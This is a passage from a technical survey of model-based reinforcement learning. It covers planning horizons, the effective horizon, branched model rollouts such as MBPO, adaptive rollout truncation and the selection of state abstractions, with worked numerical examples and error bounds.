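If an agent cannot tell some states apart, each observation stands for a mixture of states, and these mixtures tend to differ from one another less than the states do. Lefebvre and Durand prove that action variation is never larger between observations than between the underlying states. Value variation is at most κ plus the value the agent loses by acting on observations, multiplied by a factor of at most 1 that measures how much the mixtures differ.

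When no state belongs to two observations, that factor is 1 and the theorem does not guarantee any reduction in κ. Suppose four equally likely states are worth 0, 4, 6 and 10, and merging them doesn't change how well the agent acts. Merging the two worst and the two best gives observations worth 2 and 8, so κ falls from 10 to 6. Merging the best with the worst, and the middle two with each other, gives two observations worth 5 each, so κ falls to 0. The theorem's upper bound on κ is 10 in both cases.

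In their random MDPs, which had ten states merged into as few as one, action variation fell as the agent observed less of the state. Value variation also tended to fall, but at high discount factors it sometimes rose because the agent acted so much worse. The average bias was small throughout, at most about 4% of the optimal value even when planning with γ = 0. This is partly because short horizons tend to work well in random MDPs, as in the 2015 experiments, and partly because the losses were measured at γB, where competing policies often have nearly equal values. The loss is also relative to the best policy available to an agent with the same limited view, which may earn far less than a policy that uses the full state.

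### Look-ahead depth is a different quantity

*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) defines the "effective horizon" using a simple algorithm for deterministic problems, rather than as 1/(1−γ). At each step, the algorithm tries every sequence of k actions m times, each time continuing with random actions until the episode ends. It then commits to the first action of the sequence with the highest average total reward. With A possible actions, the effective horizon is the smallest value of k + log_A(m) for which the algorithm finds an optimal policy at least half the time. For episodes of T steps, the algorithm then uses T² × A^(k + log_A(m)) steps of experience.

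This look-ahead measure can be small even when 1/(1−γB) is large. Suppose an agent chooses between $1 now and $2 fifty steps later, with no decisions in between. A discounting planner needs an effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), of about 73 steps to choose the $2. The look-ahead measure is only 1, because the agent can find both totals by trying each action once and continuing to the end.

γB can also be low when the look-ahead measure is high. If only one sequence of T actions earns any reward, a planner with an exact model finds it at every γ above 0, so γB is 0. Random play almost never finds it, and the look-ahead measure is close to T.

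Laidlaw and colleagues built complete transition tables for 155 deterministic problems from Atari, Procgen and MiniGrid, three common collections of test environments, with episodes of 10 to 200 steps. In 104 of them, an agent could act optimally by always choosing the action that would be best if all later actions were random. PPO, a standard model-free algorithm, found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of those 104 problems (77%), but in only 15 of the other 51 (29%).

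Their measure also predicted how much experience PPO needed, with a rank correlation of 0.81, and was typically off by a factor of 31. An older measure, which counts how many steps ahead a planner must look if it ignores all later rewards, had a correlation of 0.69 and was typically off by a factor of about 100,000. Rewards after the search stops evidently matter a great deal, even if random play is the only way to estimate them.

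Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, made the same problems random by repeating the previous action with a 25% chance at each step. In more than half of them, choosing the action that would be best if all later actions were random still achieved a return at least 95% of the way from the lowest possible to the optimal. Many others needed two to five steps of look-ahead.

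These results support shallow search followed by an estimate of the value of everything that comes later. The experiments on the 155 problems used no discounting, so they are not evidence for a low discount factor.

### What a practitioner can estimate

κ, the spread in optimal value between states, is easiest to obtain at γ = 0, where it is the spread in the best immediate reward. A designer can often read this from the reward function. For larger γ, the optimal values in an estimated model give κ to within twice the worst value error, which is smaller at short horizons. Knowing how long the system takes to recover from its worst state gives an upper bound on κ without any model.

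Action variation is harder to estimate, because noise makes identical actions look different. Suppose two actions each lead to one of two states with equal probability. After five tries of each action, their observed distributions differ by an average of 0.49 in L1 distance, and after 25 tries by 0.22. Reducing the difference to 0.02, where δ starts to matter for a horizon of 100 steps, takes about 3,200 tries of each action. Taking the maximum over many states increases the overestimate. Knowing the mechanism, for example that visitors arrive regardless of what the website recommends, is more useful here than counting outcomes.

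The narrower quantities δ₁, δ₂ and ε all depend on optimal policies in the true environment, so a practitioner can at best bound them. Lefebvre and Durand therefore present their result as a guide for designing heuristics.

General bounds on γB are usually too loose to help much. For the two-state game, the formula of Grand-Clément and Petrik guarantees only that 1−γB is larger than about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. Allamigeon and colleagues derive simpler polynomials, and a classical bound on their roots shows that 1/(1−γB) is at most 164 steps in the game, where the true value is 6. These upper bounds on 1/(1−γB) still grow very quickly with the number of states and depend on the common denominator of the transition probabilities, which grows with the sample size when the probabilities are observed frequencies. A designer who already has an evaluation discount factor can avoid the problem by using it in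 place of γB.

Computing the look-ahead measure exactly requires the full transition table, but a practitioner with a simulator can instead run the algorithm at different depths and see which one works. Laidlaw and colleagues did this on seven full-length Atari games, for which building the table was infeasible. The algorithm beat both PPO and DQN, another standard model-free method, in two games, and beat at least one of them in three more.

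## Short simulated rollouts from real states

Laidlaw and colleagues searched a few steps ahead in an exact simulator and used random play to estimate the value of everything after that. An agent with a learned model can similarly simulate a few steps from a real state and use a learned value function to estimate the rest. This lets it account for rewards hundreds of steps away without using the model to predict that far.

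In 2019 Janner, Fu and colleagues, in *When to Trust Your Model*, built Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO) around such simulations, which they call branched rollouts. The agent repeats four steps:

1. It acts in the real environment and stores every transition.
2. It periodically refits the model to the stored transitions.
3. It picks a stored state at random, simulates k steps from there with its current policy, and stores the simulated transitions separately. It does this for many stored states.
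4. It updates its value function and policy on the simulated transitions.

Dyna, from 1990, amounts to the case k = 1. Many model-based methods before MBPO started every rollout at the beginning of the task, so an agent could practise late situations only by simulating every step before them, and developers often tested these methods on shortened tasks. With branching, an agent that has reached step 900 in the real environment can practise there by simulating a single step.

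### What the value function supplies

A k-step rollout estimates a state's value by adding the discounted simulated rewards to γ^k times the learned value of the last simulated state, and either term can introduce error.

In the stay-or-quit game, the model's chance of continuing was 4/7 instead of 2/3, so always staying seemed worth $8.24 instead of $10. Suppose the player also has a value function that correctly values being in the game at $10. Simulating one stay gives 4 + 0.9 × (4/7) × 10, or $9.14. This is more than the $9 for quitting, so the player rightly stays. Simulating two stays gives $8.70, so the player quits. But if the value function's estimate were $5, one simulated stay would give $6.57 and ten would give $8.23, so the longer rollout would be closer to the true $10. The best rollout length depends on whether the model or the value function is less accurate.

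Errors in the value function fade slowly when the discount factor is high. At γ = 0.99, an error of 10 still contributes 9.0 after ten steps and 3.7 after a hundred.

If the player trains the value function to convergence on simulated stays alone, it satisfies V = 4 + 0.9 × (4/7) × V and equals $8.24, however short the rollouts are. Short rollouts therefore don't remove the model's one-step error, which still affects the estimates through the value function. They do keep the model's inputs close to real states, where its predictions are most reliable, and away from impossible states like those in Talvitie's Shooter example.

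### Why the worst-case bound favours k = 0

Janner and colleagues first bounded the return of a policy trained on full-length rollouts. Let ε_m be the model's average total variation error on the states that the data-collecting policy visits, taken at the worst time step. Let ε_π be the largest total variation, in any state, between the action choices of the new policy and those of the data-collecting policy. With rewards up to Rmax,

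true return ≥ model return − 2γRmax(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1−γ)² − 4Rmaxε_π/(1−γ).

This bound resembles the simulation lemma but also accounts for the change of policy. The new policy may visit states where the model had little training data, and the analysis assumes this can raise the model's error by 2ε_π.

For branched rollouts of k steps, the corresponding bound is

true return ≥ branched return − 2Rmax × [γ^(k+1)ε_π/(1−γ)² + (γ^k + 2)ε_π/(1−γ) + k(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1−γ)].

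The branched return describes an agent that follows the old policy in the environment until k steps before the present, and the new policy in the model since then. The first two terms in the brackets are mainly the error from having followed the old policy earlier. They shrink as k grows, because the old policy then accounts for less of the trajectory. The last term is the error from using the model for k steps.

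Lengthening the rollout from k to k + 1 lowers the sum of the first two terms by γ^kε_π/(1−γ) and raises the last term by (ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1−γ). The increase is at least twice the decrease, even if ε_m is zero, so the bound is always best at k = 0, which means not using the model.

To check the pessimistic assumption behind this, Janner and colleagues trained models on data from one policy and measured their error as the policy changed. The error rose, but more slowly when the model had more training data. They then replaced ε_m + 2ε_π with an estimate of the model's error under the new policy, ε_m′, which also removes the 2 from the second term. With this change, an extra step improves the bound whenever γ^kε_π is larger than ε_m′. With γ at 0.99 and ε_π at 0.1, the best k is 11 if ε_m′ is 0.09, 69 if it is 0.05, and 0 if it is 0.1 or more.

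This is an argument for using a model that generalises well, but the bound guarantees nothing in these examples. With rewards up to 1, it still allows a shortfall of about 1,690 at 69 steps, although no policy can have a value above 100. It also leaves out the error of the learned value function that MBPO relies on.

### The 2019 experiments

Janner and colleagues tested MBPO on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, using the standard 1,000-step tasks. On Ant, a four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as soft actor-critic (SAC), the model-free algorithm it uses, did after 3 million. Hopper, a one-legged robot, needed the equivalent of 14 minutes of real-time experience, and the two-legged Walker2d needed 40 minutes.

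MBPO makes 20 to 40 policy updates per real step, more than usually works for model-free algorithms. These extra updates alone do not seem to explain how fast it learns, because SAC with equally frequent updates and no simulated data learned only slightly faster than usual.

On Hopper, the best schedule raised the rollout length k steadily from 1 to 15 during training. Keeping k at 1 throughout retained much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but led to worse policies than shorter ones, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for effective learning. These comparisons used fixed lengths, so they don't rule out long rollouts that stop when the model becomes unreliable.

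### An analysis that covers deterministic robots

Janner and colleagues' theory measures model error by total variation, which is a problem in MuJoCo because its robots move deterministically. When a deterministic prediction is even slightly off, the total variation is 1, as in the example of the robot at 5.00 metres. Ting-Han Fan and Peter Ramadge addressed this in *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They represent the length of a branch with a separate discount factor β, smaller than γ, so that a branch lasts about 1/(1−β) steps.

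For random transitions, suppose that the policy has not changed since the agent collected the data, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model's average total variation error is ε. The error in the predicted return is then at most

εβ/((1−β)(1−γ)) + β/(γ−β).

The second term arises because branches visit a somewhat different mix of states from full trajectories. With γ at 0.99 and β at 0.9, the bound is 900ε + 10, compared with 9,900ε for full-length rollouts. Branching lowers the bound from 99 to 19 if ε is 0.01, but raises it from 9.9 to 10.9 if ε is 0.001.

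Fan and Ramadge object that Janner and colleagues' bound favours long rollouts when the model is nearly perfect, even though errors accumulate with length. The objection is weaker than it looks, because a nearly perfect model has little error to accumulate. Fan and Ramadge's own two bounds also favour full-length rollouts once ε is below about 0.0011.

For deterministic transitions, the bound uses distances between states instead. The earlier guarantee for full rollouts holds only when γη is below 1, where η is the factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states. With branching, βη must be below 1. At β = 0.9, each step can stretch distances by up to 11%, compared with 1% for full rollouts at γ = 0.99.

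Fan and Ramadge's bounds are lowest at β = 0, where each branch is a single real state. A policy trained to maximise rewards on such branches alone would ignore the future. In many MuJoCo tasks the reward is the robot's current speed minus a penalty for effort, so that policy would do nothing. Fan and Ramadge suggest a β of about 0.9 as a compromise, but they infer it from the rollout lengths that Janner and colleagues used, so it is not independent support for those lengths. Their analysis also leaves out the learned value function, which lets MBPO use very short branches without ignoring later rewards.

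### Learning where the model is wrong

A model is often accurate in some places and poor in others, so a single k is too long for some states and too short for others. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, let the length depend on the state. They compare an h-step rollout in the model with one in the environment, both ending with the same learned value function. The two estimates differ by at most

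K × the expected sum of γ^(t+1)W(s_t) over the first h real steps,

where W is the Wasserstein error of the one-step prediction and K limits how sharply the estimated values change between nearby states.

This sum has the same form as a value function, with prediction error in place of reward, so the agent can learn it from stored transitions. In a deterministic environment, W is the distance between the predicted and the observed next state. After each transition, the agent moves its estimate of the h-step error towards W plus γ times its estimate of the (h−1)-step error from the next state. A state therefore gets a high error estimate for long rollouts if the agent soon enters a badly modelled region from it, even if the model is exact at the state itself.

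K is unknown, so the agent can't get a definite cut-off from the error estimates. Instead, it averages the value estimates from all rollout lengths up to a maximum, with weights proportional to exp(−error/τ). With τ at 0.01, as in the experiments, a length with an estimated error of 0.02 gets 14% of the weight of a length with an estimated error of zero. Length 0, which uses only the learned value function, always has an estimated error of zero. The method therefore never penalises a bad value function, and with a perfect model it weights all lengths equally.

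Xiao and colleagues tried this in a maze of four rooms with a model that was exact in three rooms and predicted random positions in the fourth. With rollouts fixed at five steps, learning diverged. The adaptive method stopped using rollouts in the fourth room and learned significantly faster than a model-free agent. It also helped in a simulated point-mass task, where the model came from an arena without walls and so was wrong only near walls.

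When the agent had to learn the model as it went along, the plain method brought no improvement because the error estimates lagged behind the changing model. The method beat the alternatives only after Xiao and colleagues trained the model on just the half of each batch with the lowest estimated errors. The resulting model was accurate in fewer places, but the agent could identify them.

### Stopping when the models disagree

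More recent methods often use an ensemble of several models trained on the same problem and treat disagreement between them as a sign of missing data. In MBPO, a randomly chosen member of the ensemble predicts each step. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025), in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this adds the members' disagreement to the simulated randomness, so trajectories spread more than real ones. Their method, Infoprop, estimates how much of the spread comes from disagreement and removes that part.

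Infoprop also measures how uncertain the corresponding real state remains given the model's prediction. It ends the rollout if this uncertainty is too high, either at one step or in total along the path. The second test catches rollouts in which many small errors add up. Frauenknecht and colleagues reported that Infoprop achieved the best results among Dyna-style methods on common MuJoCo tasks, with substantially longer rollouts. The method assumes that the ensemble is right on average, so it can't detect a mistake that all members share.

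*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) uses a similar rule to train the model itself. For each training batch, it uses multi-step predictions until the average uncertainty crosses a threshold, with a minimum of four steps.

### When long rollouts work better

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* reports successful rollouts of hundreds of steps. Its algorithm, NEUBAY, learns from a fixed log. Most such algorithms penalise actions that are rare in the log, because a learned value function tends to overestimate them. NEUBAY omits the penalty and uses long rollouts to reduce the overestimation, since the value estimate at the end of an H-step rollout is multiplied by γ^H.

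NEUBAY starts from a recorded history, picks one of 100 models and keeps it for the whole rollout. It stops only when the episode ends or the models' predictions differ more than they do on any recorded state-action pair. In 21 of 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, a quarter of the rollouts lasted at least N steps, where N ranged from 64 to 512 depending on the task. Normalisation inside the networks limits how far a simulated state can move at each step. In a test on one robot, predictions without this normalisation diverged after about ten steps.

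Stricter stopping rules made the results much worse. On twelve datasets from simulated walking and running robots, the average score was 80.1 with the most permissive threshold. It fell to 45.1 when NEUBAY stopped at the level of disagreement that 1% of recorded pairs exceed, and to 22.5 at the level that 10% exceed. The shorter rollouts led NEUBAY to severely overestimate values, as expected from the γ^H argument. The comparison somewhat favours long rollouts, though, because the other settings had been tuned for the most permissive threshold.

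Methods with explicit safeguards against overestimation still outscored NEUBAY on some tasks. VIPO scored slightly higher on these datasets, at 83.6, and LEQ scored 64.9 on maze tasks, against NEUBAY's 28.8. Long rollouts thus seem necessary for NEUBAY because it has no other strong protection against overestimation, but they are not better in general.

Shorter rollouts remain common when the agent can keep collecting data. *WIMLE* (2026) uses one or two steps on easy control tasks and up to eight on hard ones. Its performance on one humanoid task remained stable with rollouts of up to 40 steps, but extra steps bring diminishing gains and take more computation.

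A small amount of simulated data can also help value learning. The log records the results of the old policy's actions, but the value function must estimate returns for the current policy's actions, which the agent may never have tried in those states. *MAD-TD* (2024) therefore replaces a small fraction of each training batch with the model's one-step predictions for the current policy's actions in the same recorded states. This stabilises learning when the agent makes many updates per real step, and the exact fraction matters little over a wide range. Model errors have limited influence because most of the batch is still real data.

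### Replanning from real observations

Some agents use short rollouts to choose actions rather than to train a policy. *HaM-World* samples sequences of six actions, simulates them, and scores each by its predicted rewards plus the learned value of the final state. It carries out only the first action of the resulting plan, observes the real outcome, and plans again from there.

In the test of planning depth described earlier, its returns were as follows.

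| Task | Best depth | Return at 6 steps | Return at best depth | Return at 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | 12 | 58.9 | 63.6 | 61.7 |
| Cheetah Run | 14 | 184.4 | 196.2 | 168.1 |
| Finger Spin | 6 | 254.0 | 254.0 | 36.0 |
| Reacher Easy | 6 | 150.6 | 150.6 | 126.0 |

The drop at 20 steps may partly reflect the less thorough search mentioned earlier. Planning that far ahead also took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long.

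When an agent replans at every step, it never starts a later decision from a bad prediction for step six. That prediction does harm only if it changes the first action. A comparison between HaM-World and TD-MPC2, which also replans at every step, is consistent with this. HaM-World's model had lower prediction error than TD-MPC2's on all four tasks over three and five steps, but higher error over 20 steps without new observations. HaM-World still earned higher returns on every task, although the two systems differ in other ways too.

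The planner doesn't need to pick the best action sequence very often. In 600 test situations, HaM-World ranked the truly best of 64 sequences first only 33% of the time, and TD-MPC2 did so 15% of the time. Most of the estimate of long-term reward comes from the value function. With HaM-World's discount factor of 0.99 and a constant reward, the six simulated steps would make up only about 6% of the total value.

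Replanning can't undo an irreversible action, however. In the stay-or-quit game, a player who quits because of a wrong model gets no further observations to replan from.

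## Choosing how coarsely to describe states

Shorter horizons and shorter rollouts limit the damage from a model's errors. An agent with little data can also reduce the errors themselves by describing its situation in less detail. A delivery robot that records its position to the nearest metre instead of the nearest centimetre has 10,000 times fewer positions to learn about, and so on average 10,000 times as many samples of each, but its model treats different places as the same.

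With a state abstraction like this one, the agent counts transitions between groups of raw (original) states, averages the rewards within each group and plans in the resulting abstract model. It then takes the action planned for each group in every raw state of that group. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, David Abel's 2020 thesis, sets three requirements for an abstraction: it should keep near-optimal behaviour possible, be efficient to construct, and make planning or learning faster.

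Solving the abstract model by repeatedly applying the Bellman equation gives the same values as fitted Q-iteration, a model-free method, if the fitted functions must be constant within each group (*Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). The choice of groups therefore matters equally for both approaches.

### Which states an agent can merge without loss

In 2006, Li, Walsh and Littman classified exact abstractions by what merged states must have in common. Walsh, Li and Littman summarise the results in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. The strictest criterion requires merged states to have, for each action, the same expected reward and the same probability of moving to each group. Researchers usually call this bisimulation or model irrelevance; bisimulation appeared earlier as a training loss. *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance,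 and corresponding regret bounds* distinguishes the two and finds that bisimulation allows coarser groups.

A looser criterion requires only that merged states have the same optimal action values, meaning that each action, followed by optimal behaviour, is worth the same in all of them. A state that leads to a guaranteed $10 could then be merged with one that leads to a coin flip for $20 or nothing, since both are worth $10 on average. The loosest criterion requires only that the same action be best in all merged states.

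Planning in the abstract model and Q-learning both give an optimal policy under the first two criteria, but both can fail under the loosest one. Suppose an agent can go left, which pays nothing and leads to room A, or right, which pays $1 and leads to room B. In both rooms the best action is to press a button, which ends the task and pays $10 in A and $2 in B. Because the rooms share a best action, the agent can merge them under this criterion. The merged room has a single value, so going right looks $1 better. With γ at 0.9, however, going left is worth $9 and going right only $2.80.

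The agent can still follow the optimal policy using the merged description, by going left and then pressing the button. Walsh and colleagues note that methods that search directly over policies may therefore work. Planning fails because it compares actions by the values of the states they lead to, and merging A with B gives them the same value.

Their example is a grid in which each state also records a colour and a counter. One action changes the colour, with a penalty that depends on the current colour. To preserve all optimal action values, the agent must keep the colour and both coordinates but can drop the counter. If it preserves only the best action and its value, it can drop the colour too, and planning remains optimal. If it preserves only the best action, it can drop everything except its horizontal position, but planning then gives a suboptimal policy.

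### The loss from an approximate abstraction

Few real states match exactly. In *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015) bound the planning loss when states match only approximately. They consider the abstract model an agent would get from unlimited data, in which each group's rewards and transition probabilities are averages over its raw states, weighted by how often each appears in the data.

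The reward error ε_R is the largest difference between a raw state's expected reward for an action and the average for its group. The transition error ε_T is the largest L1 distance between a raw state's probabilities of moving to each group and the corresponding averages for its own group. A model with these errors is an approximate homomorphism of the environment. If both errors are zero, a policy that is optimal in the model is optimal in the environment.

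Let G be the number of groups, |A| the number of actions, and n the smallest number of samples for any combination of group and action. With probability at least 1−δ,

planning loss ≤ 2/(1−γ)² × (Appr + Estm),

where

Appr = ε_R + γRmaxε_T/(2(1−γ)),

Estm = Rmax/(1−γ) × √(log(2G|A|/δ)/(2n)).

Appr is the approximation error and Estm is the estimation error. Each bounds an error in a one-step calculation of reward plus discounted next value. Adding up such errors over all steps gives one factor of 1/(1−γ), as in the simulation lemma. The other factor comes from Singh and Yee (1994), who showed that an agent that always picks the action with the highest estimated value loses at most 2/(1−γ) times the largest error in those estimates.

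Unlike the bound for shallow planning, Estm does not include the number of policies. Its proof applies Hoeffding's inequality only to the optimal value function of the abstract model with unlimited data, which does not depend on the sample. The tradeoff is that the full bound on estimation error has three factors of 1/(1−γ) instead of two.

Suppose γ is 0.9, Rmax is 1, δ is 0.05 and there are two actions. A designer has 200,000 evenly spread samples and two candidate abstractions. One has 1,000 states and is exact. The other has 10 states, exact rewards and a transition error of 0.05.

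The 1,000-state abstraction has 100 samples for each state and action, so its estimation error is about 2.38. The 10-state abstraction has 10,000 samples for each, which lowers the estimation error to 0.18. Adding its approximation error of 0.225 gives 0.41, far below 2.38. Multiplying 2.38 and 0.41 by 2/(1−γ)², which is 200 here, gives the bounds on the loss.

| Total samples | Bound with 1,000 states | Bound with 10 states |
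|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 475 | 82 |
| 2 million | 150 | 57 |
| 19 million | 49 | 49 |
| 200 million | 15 | 46 |

The finer abstraction has the smaller bound only beyond about 19 million samples. Halving the coarse abstraction's transition error would quadruple that threshold to 76 million.

No policy in this problem can lose more than 10, so every bound in the table is vacuous. The finer abstraction's bound falls below 10 after about 450 million samples, and the coarser abstraction's never falls below 45. Only the ranking of the bounds is informative, and because they are upper limits, the true losses may cross at a quite different amount of data than the bounds do.

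Uneven data increase the estimation error, because n is the number of samples for the rarest combination of group and action. If a single combination in the 1,000-state model had 4 samples instead of 100, the error would rise fivefold, to 11.9, even if the agent never needed that action.

### Testing whether the data justify more detail

A designer can calculate the estimation errors from the log but doesn't know ε_R or ε_T. Measuring them directly would take an accurate model of the raw states, and the lack of data for such a model is the reason for using an abstraction at all. Jiang and colleagues get round this by comparing the two abstract models with each other. Their test requires the candidates to be nested, which means that the finer abstraction only splits groups of the coarser one. It has three steps:

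1. Estimate the coarse model and solve it. This gives a value Q for each coarse group and action, which all the fine groups inside it share.
2. For each fine group and action, average the logged rewards plus γ times the highest Q at the logged next state.
3. Find the largest difference between these averages and Q, called the Bellman residual. Choose the fine abstraction if the residual is at least twice the fine abstraction's estimation error, calculated with δ/3 in place of δ. Otherwise keep the coarse one.

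To illustrate the residual, suppose the stay-or-quit game uses different dice in odd and even rounds, so that after a stay it continues with probability 5/6 in odd rounds and 1/2 in even rounds. A log with equal numbers of odd and even rounds gives a merged probability of 2/3, so the coarse model values staying at $10 and quitting at $9. With unlimited data, the averages for staying in the second step are 4 + 0.9 × (5/6) × 10, or $11.50, in odd rounds and 4 + 0.9 × (1/2) × 10, or $8.50, in even rounds. Both differ from the coarse value of $10 by $1.50, which is the residual. A player who follows the coarse model always stays, and from an even round this earns about $0.25 less than the best policy, which is to quit in even rounds.

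The test would need many samples to detect this. Because the largest reward is $9, the threshold allows for values of up to $90, and it falls to $1.50 only after nearly 50,000 samples of each action in each state. A player who knew that no position was worth more than $11 could scale the threshold down accordingly and would need only about 700.

In the example with 1,000 and 10 states, the threshold at 200,000 samples is about 5, half the largest possible value. Apart from noise, the residual can't exceed the coarse abstraction's approximation error of 0.225, so the test should keep the coarse abstraction, which also has the smaller error bound at this sample size. Without noise, the test would switch to the fine abstraction no earlier than about 98 million samples, roughly five times the 19 million at which the bounds cross.

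### Why the test needs no model of the raw states

Every average in the test is over a coarse or fine group, so the amount of data the test needs depends on the number of groups, not the number of raw states. If the fine abstraction is exact, the residual estimates the coarse model's one-step error directly. The problem is harder when both abstractions are approximate, because the designer needs to know how much worse the coarse one is but can measure only how far apart the two models are.

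Jiang and colleagues prove that the distance between the models is a reasonable substitute, because the fine model lies roughly on a line between the environment and the coarse model. For any value function that is constant within coarse groups, each raw state and action has a reward plus discounted next value. The fine model averages these numbers over fine groups, and the coarse model averages them over larger groups.

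Suppose the fine average is off by x for some raw state. Another raw state in the same fine group must lie on the other side of the average, so the two states differ by at least x. Because the abstractions are nested, both states also belong to the same coarse group, so the coarse average is off by at least x/2 for one of them. The fine model's error is therefore at most twice the coarse model's error. A similar argument shows that the distance between the two models is at most the coarse model's error. The fine model's error plus the distance between the two models is therefore at most three times the coarse model's error.

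If the coarse abstraction merges all states into one, its values are the same everywhere, so the calculation cannot detect any error in the fine model's transitions. The proof deals with this by considering two cases. When the fine abstraction is the better choice, underestimating its error only makes it more likely to be chosen. When the coarse abstraction is better, its values are close to the true optimal values, which are sensitive to the errors that matter.

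### The guarantee and the need for nested candidates

With probability at least 1−δ, the loss of the selected abstraction is at most 2/(1−γ)² times the smaller of these two quantities:

- the fine abstraction's Appr plus (3−γ)/(1−γ) times its Estm,
- (3−γ)/(1−γ) times the coarse abstraction's Appr plus (1+γ)/(1−γ) times its Estm.

Both estimation errors use δ/3. Jiang and colleagues call the test near-optimal because this guarantee is at most the better of the two individual bounds times a further factor proportional to the effective horizon. The factor isn't small. When γ is 0.9, the fractions are 21 and 19, and the guarantee in the example above is about 1,700, compared with 82 for a designer who already knew that the coarse abstraction was better. The paper has no experiments with the test, so the argument for it is the form of the guarantee, in which the loss depends on the better candidate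 and grows only polynomially with the horizon.

For a longer sequence of nested abstractions, the procedure starts with the coarsest and compares the current choice with the next finer one until the list ends. The proof depends on this order. Each comparison bounds the loss of the selected abstraction by the approximation and estimation errors of the rejected one, and such bounds cannot automatically be combined across successive comparisons. Jiang and colleagues found a version that can, but only when the current choice is always the coarser of the two. An extra factor in the bound can grow with each comparison, so the guarantee covers only a small, fixed number of candidates.

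The main restriction is that the test can only compare nested descriptions, where each finer description subdivides the groups of states in the coarser one. A designer can compare position alone with position plus speed, and then with position, speed and battery level. The test cannot compare position plus speed with position plus battery level, because neither subdivides the groups of the other. Ten features have 1,024 possible subsets, and a nested sequence can include at most 11 of them. Jiang and colleagues left general feature selection to future work.

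### Other ways to choose an abstraction

Earlier tests had weaker guarantees. In 2005, Jong and Stone proposed dropping features on which the optimal action does not depend. This aims for the loosest kind of merging, so it can lead to a bad policy even with unlimited data, as in the fork example. In 2013, Hallak and colleagues proposed a test with a stronger guarantee, which checks whether the coarse model is an exact homomorphism of the fine one. They proved that the test eventually finds an exact abstraction if the candidates include one, but their proof does not cover limited data or cases where all candidates are approximate. The user also has to choose how quickly the test's threshold falls as the data grow.

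A designer could instead compute a policy under each abstraction and compare the policies on a second log. Importance sampling does this without a model, by reweighting logged trajectories according to how likely the new policy is to produce them. Its estimates are unbiased, and their accuracy does not depend on the number of states. But if the new policy is deterministic, a trajectory counts only if every logged action matches the policy's choice. If each logged action was a random choice between two equally likely options, a ten-step trajectory matches with probability 1/1,024. A log of 200,000 steps contains 20,000 such trajectories, and only about 20 of them would match. For 100-step trajectories, the probability of a match is below one in 10³⁰.

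The alternative is to estimate a model from the second log and evaluate the policies in it. The cross-validation used earlier to choose a discount factor worked this way and did well, but those problems had only ten states. With a million raw states and two actions, a log of 200,000 steps leaves most state-action pairs with no samples. Merging states in the validation model would solve this, but the designer would then need a good abstraction for that model before using it to compare others.

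Farahmand and Szepesvári's 2011 method has a similar difficulty. It ranks value functions by their Bellman residuals and estimates each residual with an additional fitted function, and its guarantee depends on how well that function fits. An abstraction is a way of fitting such functions, so a designer who knew which abstraction to use for validation could have planned with it.

Ortner and colleagues studied an agent that selects a representation while it explores, by checking whether each one correctly predicts the rewards of a trajectory. Their 2014 bound on the total loss depends on the combined size of all the candidates. Jiang and colleagues note that, with a fixed log of data, an agent could improve on this bound by always choosing the finest abstraction.

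### Merging states can make samples dependent

Jiang and colleagues assume that the samples are independent, which is often untrue when an agent collects data as it acts. Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022), in *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show that merging states can itself create the dependence. In the game with two dice, for example, if the player stays in round 1, the game continues with probability 5/6. If it continues, the next stay is in round 2, where the probability of continuing is 1/2. If it ends, the next stay is in round 1 of a new game, where the probability is 5/6 again. When the player records only "in", each outcome therefore depends on the one before. Recording odd and even rounds separately would remove the dependence.

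Hoeffding's inequality and similar results for independent samples do not apply to such data, so Starre and colleagues use inequalities for martingales, which allow each sample's distribution to depend on everything that came before. With these, they show that the counts still approach an average of the raw transition probabilities, weighted by how often the agent acted in each raw state. The weights change with the agent's behaviour, so the model has no single fixed target, but any such average is a valid abstract model if the merged states are similar enough.

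Starre and colleagues use this to extend R-MAX, an exploration algorithm that treats every action as maximally rewarding until the agent has tried it often enough. An agent that merges similar states into groups still reaches near-optimal performance in a number of steps polynomial in the number of groups, apart from a loss that depends on the quality of the abstraction.

The result covers a single given abstraction. How to choose between several abstractions online is less settled. In their survey *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction*, Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022) report that the analysis by Ortner and colleagues is invalid, because it builds on an earlier proof that contains an error and uses an inequality that requires independent samples.

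### Tournaments between value functions

For fixed logs, later work compares value functions instead of abstractions, so the candidates no longer need to be nested. The value functions can come from any mixture of models, abstractions and model-free algorithms. *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* (Xie and Jiang, 2020) introduced a tournament in which each pair of candidates defines its own abstraction.

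To compare two candidates, the method rounds their values to a fixed resolution. It puts two state-action pairs in the same group only if each candidate gives both pairs the same rounded value. With values from 0 to 10 and a resolution of 0.5, there are at most about 400 groups, however many raw states there are. The method then averages the observed reward plus the discounted next value within each group and measures how far a candidate's values are from these averages. A candidate's score is the largest distance found in any of its comparisons, and the method selects the candidate with the lowest score.

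If one candidate is the true optimal value function, any grouping based on it preserves the optimal action values, apart from rounding. By the 2006 results, that candidate is then the only function consistent with the abstract model, so each wrong candidate has a large error when compared with it. Comparisons between two wrong candidates may be meaningless, but they do no harm because the true function has a low error in every comparison.

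The number of samples required grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so the tournament can handle far more candidates than the 2015 test. It also grows with 1/ε⁴, where ε is the acceptable loss as a share of the largest possible value. Halving ε therefore takes 16 times as much data, rather than the usual four, because a finer resolution also creates more groups. The number of samples also grows with the eighth power of the effective horizon.

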